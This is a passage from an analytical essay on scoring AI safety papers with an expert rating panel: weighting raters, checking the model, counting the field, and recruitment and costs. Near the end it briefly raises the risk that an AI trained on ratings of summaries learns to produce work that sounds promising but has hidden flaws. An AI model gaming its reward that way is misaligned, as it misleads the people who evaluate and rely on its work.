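*Auditing the Auditors* instead weights raters by how predictable they are. It fits the ordinary model and measures how far each rater's ratings fall from its predictions, then refits the model, weighting each rater by one over the variance of those errors. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps full influence as long as their position explains the disagreement. On Community Notes data from July 2023 to June 2024, this lowered the mean absolute error in predicting the following week's ratings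 by 5.7% and the median absolute error by 28%. The paper also proves that these weights give the most precise scores in their class, assuming that raters report honestly, the numbers of raters and notes grow without limit, and the mean rater position is known.

Goyal and colleagues considered the same kind of weighting and rejected it. A strict partisan is very predictable once the model has estimated which side they are on, and so is someone who marks everything "helpful". Both would gain influence even though their ratings tell us nothing about quality. In Goyal and colleagues' data, weights of this type rose sharply with how extreme a rater was. This objection seems decisive for a bridging score, and the results in *Auditing the Auditors* don't answer it, because they measure how well the model predicts ratings, and partisans' ratings are easy to predict.

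Equal weights are safer than this method on a small panel, where chance alone would make the method's weights too unreliable to use. Fitting 160 numbers to 320 ratings from 40 experts leaves about four independent errors per expert. Even if all 40 were equally accurate, an expert at the 95th percentile of luck would get about 13 times the weight of one at the 5th.

*Auditing the Auditors* suggests that rewarding raters for matching the final verdict can make them conform. In September 2022, X began tying people's right to write notes to how often their ratings matched that verdict. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their estimated agreement with a note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53, as if they were following their own opinions less. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. X changed other rules at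 about the same time, so the evidence for conformity is not conclusive. A panel can easily avoid the risk by collecting ratings before any discussion and never basing pay or invitations on agreement with the final scores.

### Checks to run before using the scores

The organiser can run the first check before any expert reads a paper. They invent qualities, leans and positions, generate ratings for exactly the 320 cells in the plan, fit the model, and compare the scores with the invented qualities. A few hundred repetitions show how accurate the scores can be if the model's assumptions hold. With known schools and a noise ratio of 1.5, the correlation for the ordinary papers should be slightly below 0.85. It also helps to repeat the simulation without camps, to see how often the model finds a division that doesn't exist. Small samples can mislead even in good conditions. In simulations where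 101 raters each rated all 100 items, Gamba and colleagues' anchor estimates still scattered around the theoretical value.

Once the real ratings are in, refitting the model 40 times, leaving out a different expert each time, shows who has unusual influence. In a 3–3 group, losing one rater typically moves a paper's score by about 0.2σ. If the score moves by twice that, the expert's written comments are worth reading, since they may reveal either a misunderstanding or a flaw that the others missed. If removing one expert changes the scores of many papers that expert never rated, the estimated positions or the anchor is probably unstable.

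Split halves measure how much random noise is left in the scores. The organiser divides each paper's six ratings into two sets of three, with both schools in each set, and correlates the two sets of scores. If the noise ratio is 1.5, the correlation should be about 0.54. With only 40 papers, the result could easily be 0.1 higher or lower by chance, so this check will detect a very noisy panel but not a slightly noisy one. It can't detect a misplaced anchor or a shared mistake, because both halves would have the same fault.

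If the model estimates positions from ratings, its loss can have several low points, and the fitting program may stop at any of them. Running the program from 50 or 100 random starting values checks for this and is quick on a table this small. Some runs will swap the two ends of the axis, which doesn't change the quality estimates. But if two runs fit almost equally well and rank the papers differently, the ratings don't support either ranking. If positions are fixed from labels, there is only one solution, so this check is unnecessary.

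The most important test is whether the camp term, u × v, improves predictions of ratings that the model hasn't seen. The organiser hides one rating, fits the model with and without the term, predicts the hidden rating both ways, and repeats this for all 320. With known schools and camp variance at half the noise variance, including the term should lower the mean squared error on the ordinary papers by about a quarter. At a fifth of the noise variance, the reduction would be just under a tenth. To check whether a gain that small could be chance, the organiser can shuffle the school labels among the experts and rerun the test a few hundred times. If the true labels predict no better than most shuffled ones, the panel has no detectable division along those lines, and it would be more honest to publish an average adjusted for leniency.

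## How many experts are there, and what would enough ratings cost?

The calculations so far have assumed 40 experts, 20 from each school. Recruiting them would be hard because the field is small and its schools are of very different sizes. Funding their ratings would be easier.

### Counting the field

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, according to a count of 70 organisations. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The researcher who made the count found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

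Other researchers soon found mistakes. The count left out people in universities and companies who do safety research but don't call it that, and it missed many Chinese groups. It listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there said there were about 18. It also included one organisation twice, and not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had been revised upward and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher.

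No total for 2026 seems to exist. If the field kept growing at 21% a year, the rate fitted to the 2025 count, it would now have about 730 people. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a partial figure from the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 count had only 85 people at the first three. Much of the gap is probably due to Glass.ai's broader definition, which included security work, temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called Glass.ai's estimates too low but wouldn't give their own.

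### From 600 people to a panel

Most of these people couldn't or wouldn't join a panel. The table below starts with 600 people, a tenth of whom belong to the smaller of two schools, and gives a rough guess of how many remain at each step.

| Step | Share remaining | Larger school | Smaller school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the field | – | 540 | 60 |
| Can judge the papers in question | 1/2 | 270 | 30 |
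| Has no conflict of interest | 3/5 | 162 | 18 |
| Agrees to take part | 1/3 | 54 | 6 |
| Finishes the work | 65% | 35 | 4 |

This gives 39 experts, almost exactly the size of the example panel, but only four of them come from the smaller school.

The first share is a guess. For the second, we assume that the organiser excludes everyone at the four large AI companies, because the scores might be used to train or compare those companies' systems. Those companies employ about 40% of the field if we replace the 2025 figures for them with Glass.ai's.

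The acceptance rate is the least certain number in the table, and studies that recruited researchers give only a rough idea of it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid researchers in natural language processing to write and review research proposals. They advertised in a Slack channel with 1,426 members, on social media and at a conference, and 104 people took part. Even if all 104 came from the Slack channel, they would be only 7% of its members. Participants had to be in the US and have published at a major conference, so more people may have been willing. Personal invitations should also do better than an advertisement. But at 7%, the smaller school in the table would supply about one expert.

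The completion rate comes from the follow-up by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 66 researchers to turn proposals into finished projects. Each project took about 100 hours, and 43 researchers finished. All but one of the dropouts left for personal reasons. Rating eight papers is a much smaller job, so fewer people should quit, but rating 50 papers would take longer than one of those projects.

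Together, these steps leave 6.5% of each school. A school would need about 300 members to supply 20 experts, so a panel with 20 experts from each school would require a field of about 600 people, split almost evenly between the two.

### The smallest school sets the limit

Every paper needs raters from both sides, so the number of papers a panel can score is at most:

(experts in the smaller school × ratings each gives) / (ratings each paper needs from that school)

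If the four experts from the smaller school give eight ratings each and every paper needs three of those ratings, the panel can score ten papers. Recruiting another hundred people from the larger school wouldn't raise that number. Covering 40 papers would take 30 ratings from each of the four.

Some real schools may be even smaller than the one in the table. The 2025 count assigns each organisation to one research area. It lists about 120 people in interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, but only eight active in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason. Five of those eight work at one organisation, Dovetail Research. If Dovetail submits a paper and its staff can't rate it, the other three people in the area would all have to agree to do so.

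AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, has a similar problem. The count lists 11 people in this area, ten of them at Redwood Research. People at other organisations also work on control, but they are counted under other areas. Research areas also don't match schools of thought, since two people who study interpretability can disagree about whether experiments on current models are very useful. Dividing experts by what they believe could give a more even split, but nobody has counted them that way.

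An organiser could get more raters in each group by merging small schools into broader ones, such as everyone who thinks experiments on current models are poor evidence about more capable ones. But the organiser would then be assuming that people in a merged group judge papers alike, and the score wouldn't show any disagreement between them.

### What 200 papers would cost

The cost of a panel's ratings is:

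papers × ratings per paper × hours per rating × hourly pay

Suppose an organiser wants ten ratings for each of 200 papers, a rating takes three hours, and experts earn $150 an hour. That comes to 2,000 ratings, 6,000 hours and $900,000. If 40 experts split the work equally, each would rate 50 papers, which would take 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work.

Getting 40 ratings per paper would require every expert to read every paper. This would take each expert 600 hours, or about 15 weeks, and cost $3.6 million in total. The example panel's 320 ratings would take each expert 24 hours and cost $144,000 in total.

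Three hours is a plausible estimate for rating a full paper, though a long theoretical one could take much more. The time depends mostly on what the experts read. In the 2024 study, reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on a research proposal, typically 900 to 1,200 words long. In the follow-up, they spent 52.5 minutes on a short paper and its code. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to check criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours on 109 sets of ratings, or about 4.3 hours per set. Scoring a paper would probably take less time than judging the roughly 35 criticisms in each set.

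The rates experts earn for training AI models give some idea of what raters would be paid. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, pays an average of $111 an hour, according to its website. It advertises $60 to $150 for lawyers and $110 to $250 for doctors. Mercor pays its experts over $4 million a day and takes in about $2 billion a year. If those figures cover the same period, clients pay over a third more than the experts receive, so an average expert costs a client about $150 an hour.

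Rarer specialists can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes an advertisement offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. A chemist with a PhD is perhaps the closest match to an alignment researcher, and can earn up to $200 an hour at the data company Alignerr, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*. Academic studies pay far less. The 2024 study paid $25 per review and the follow-up paid $50, or about $47 and $57 an hour.

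The next table shows what 2,000 ratings would cost at three rates of pay.

| What experts read, and time per rating | Hours for each of 40 experts | $50 an hour | $150 an hour | $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposal, 32 minutes | 27 | $53,000 | $160,000 | $430,000 |
| Short paper with code, 52.5 minutes | 44 | $88,000 | $260,000 | $700,000 |
| Full paper, 3 hours (assumed) | 150 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $2.4 million |
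| Full paper and its reviews, 4.3 hours | 215 | $430,000 | $1.3 million | $3.4 million |

Finding enough expert hours may be harder than paying for them. Reviewers in the two studies of research ideas worked for an average of two to three hours each, and the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues worked for about ten. At ten hours per person, 6,000 hours of rating would take about 600 people, which is everyone in the 2025 count. The example panel needs 24 hours from each expert, more than twice what those scientists worked. Higher pay might persuade people to do more, but some alignment researchers already earn high salaries and have little spare time.

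### Rating summaries instead of papers

Using short summaries can cut the cost of each rating, since a 32-minute rating takes less than a fifth as long as a three-hour one. But reviewers also agree less when they have less information.

Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting each proposal's reviewers into two random halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the proposals and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 papers on language models.

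The 56.1% agreement implies that a single review has a reliability of roughly 0.1, if scores are normally distributed and "agreeing" means that the second half puts a proposal on the same side of the median. The same calculation gives about 0.27 for the ICLR papers, close to the earlier estimates for other conferences. A reliability of 0.1 means that the noise in one rating is about three times the standard deviation of quality, twice the ratio assumed for full papers. Matching the precision of six ratings of a full paper would therefore take 24 ratings of a summary.

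| | Full paper | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings needed for similar precision | 6 | 24 |
| Hours per rating | 3 | 0.53 |
| Total hours per paper | 18 | 13 |
| Raters needed from each school | 3 | 12 |

The saving in hours shrinks to about 30%, and a small school is unlikely to have 12 people available. This comparison may underestimate how reliable ratings based on summaries are. All the proposals were about prompting language models, so they may have differed less in quality than a typical set of alignment papers, which would lower agreement between raters. The proposals also described research that nobody had done yet, whereas a summary of a finished paper can include its results.

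In the follow-up, reviewers scored 43 of the proposals again after researchers had carried them out. On a 10-point scale, the average overall score fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for ideas from an AI system and from 4.6 to 4.0 for ideas from human experts. The final difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. In most cases, scores before and after the work correlated only weakly, so ratings of a proposal may not predict ratings of its results well.

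A summary could easily leave out some of the problems reviewers found in the finished projects, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods or an unusual choice of metric. If a developer used ratings of summaries as a training reward, an AI system could learn to produce work that sounds promising but has flaws only a reader of the full paper would catch. Using summaries to choose which papers the experts read in full is safer.

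### Training junior raters

Junior AI safety researchers far outnumber senior ones. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are likely to complete research fellowships in the field in 2026, several times the number who worked in it full-time the year before. Organisations already struggle to find enough senior people to supervise the fellows.

If all raters take equally long, the precision of a score on a fixed budget depends on hourly pay multiplied by the noise variance of one rating. A junior rater at $50 an hour is better value than a senior one at $150 if the junior's noise variance is less than three times the senior's, or the standard deviation less than about 1.7 times. Many junior researchers could probably meet that standard, and most reviewers in the 2024 study were PhD students or postdocs.

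The calculation leaves out mistakes that most juniors share. Training may also help less than we'd hope, since the psychiatrists who rated AI responses still disagreed widely after being trained. Junior researchers learn much of their judgment from mentors. If most fellowships teach one school's methods, a panel of former fellows would have an anchor close to that school, and some of its members may know the other school's work only by reputation.

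An organiser can test this by having three juniors and three seniors from each school rate the same 20 papers. At three hours per rating, the juniors' 120 ratings would cost $18,000 and the seniors' $54,000. The comparison would show whether the juniors are noisier and whether they systematically favour different papers. With only 20 papers, it could miss small differences.

### Asking AI models to rate

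In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI models wrote 23,652 reviews of 150 papers at an average cost of 5.8 cents each. At that price, 2,000 ratings would cost only $116. But the models rated the same papers very differently. When the papers carried a statement that their authors had used no AI, the models' average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43.

Differences in strictness between AI models are easy to correct because every model can rate every paper. Shared mistakes are a greater worry. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of the pairs they compared, versus about 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI ratings therefore probably contain less independent information than three human ones. It's also unclear which school a model belongs to, or whether an update would change its position.

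The AI reviewers were still good at finding problems. Scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models tested, to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But the AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human ones, partly because they didn't know the conventions of a subfield. Newer models have come out since. An organiser could give experts a list of AI-written criticisms to check alongside each paper, although this might make the experts' errors more alike, since they would all start with the same list.

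### Reusing ratings

The cheapest ratings are those that already exist. ICLR publishes its review scores, and Si and colleagues collected them for 1,200 papers on language models. But fitting the bridging model requires knowing which ratings came from the same person, and outsiders usually can't tell because conference reviewers are anonymous. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is good enough to publish, not whether it would help make AI systems safe.

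A panel can reuse its own ratings more easily. The papers that everyone rates can help place new raters for years, as long as they haven't already seen the scores. The panel can also use the ratings to train a reward model and test later versions of it without paying the experts again. Kim and colleagues similarly turned their scientists' judgments into a benchmark for AI reviewers, so nobody has to repeat the 469 hours of work for each new model.

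Old ratings become less useful as research changes. Experts may change their minds about a method after it fails, and a reward model tested on papers from 2026 could do badly on what AI systems write in 2028. If developers keep choosing versions by the same ratings, the winning version's score also tends to overstate its quality (the winner's curse). Some of the budget therefore has to go to new ratings every year.

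### Research time forgone

Rating papers takes time away from research. If a researcher works 1,800 hours a year, 6,000 hours is 3.3 years of one researcher's work, or about 0.6% of the hours 600 people work in a year. Having 40 experts each read all 200 papers would take about 2.2% of those hours. The research projects in the 2025 follow-up took an average of 103 hours each, so 6,000 hours would be enough for about 58 of them.

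A panel would sometimes pay researchers for reading they would have done anyway, so not all of that time is lost. Carefully reading the other school's work might also improve their own.

The burden would be very uneven, though. If agent foundations were one of the two schools and had to provide five of the ten ratings for each paper, its eight researchers would spend 3,000 hours on the panel, or 375 hours each, about a fifth of their working year. The larger school would also spend 3,000 hours, but its 500 members would spend only six hours each.
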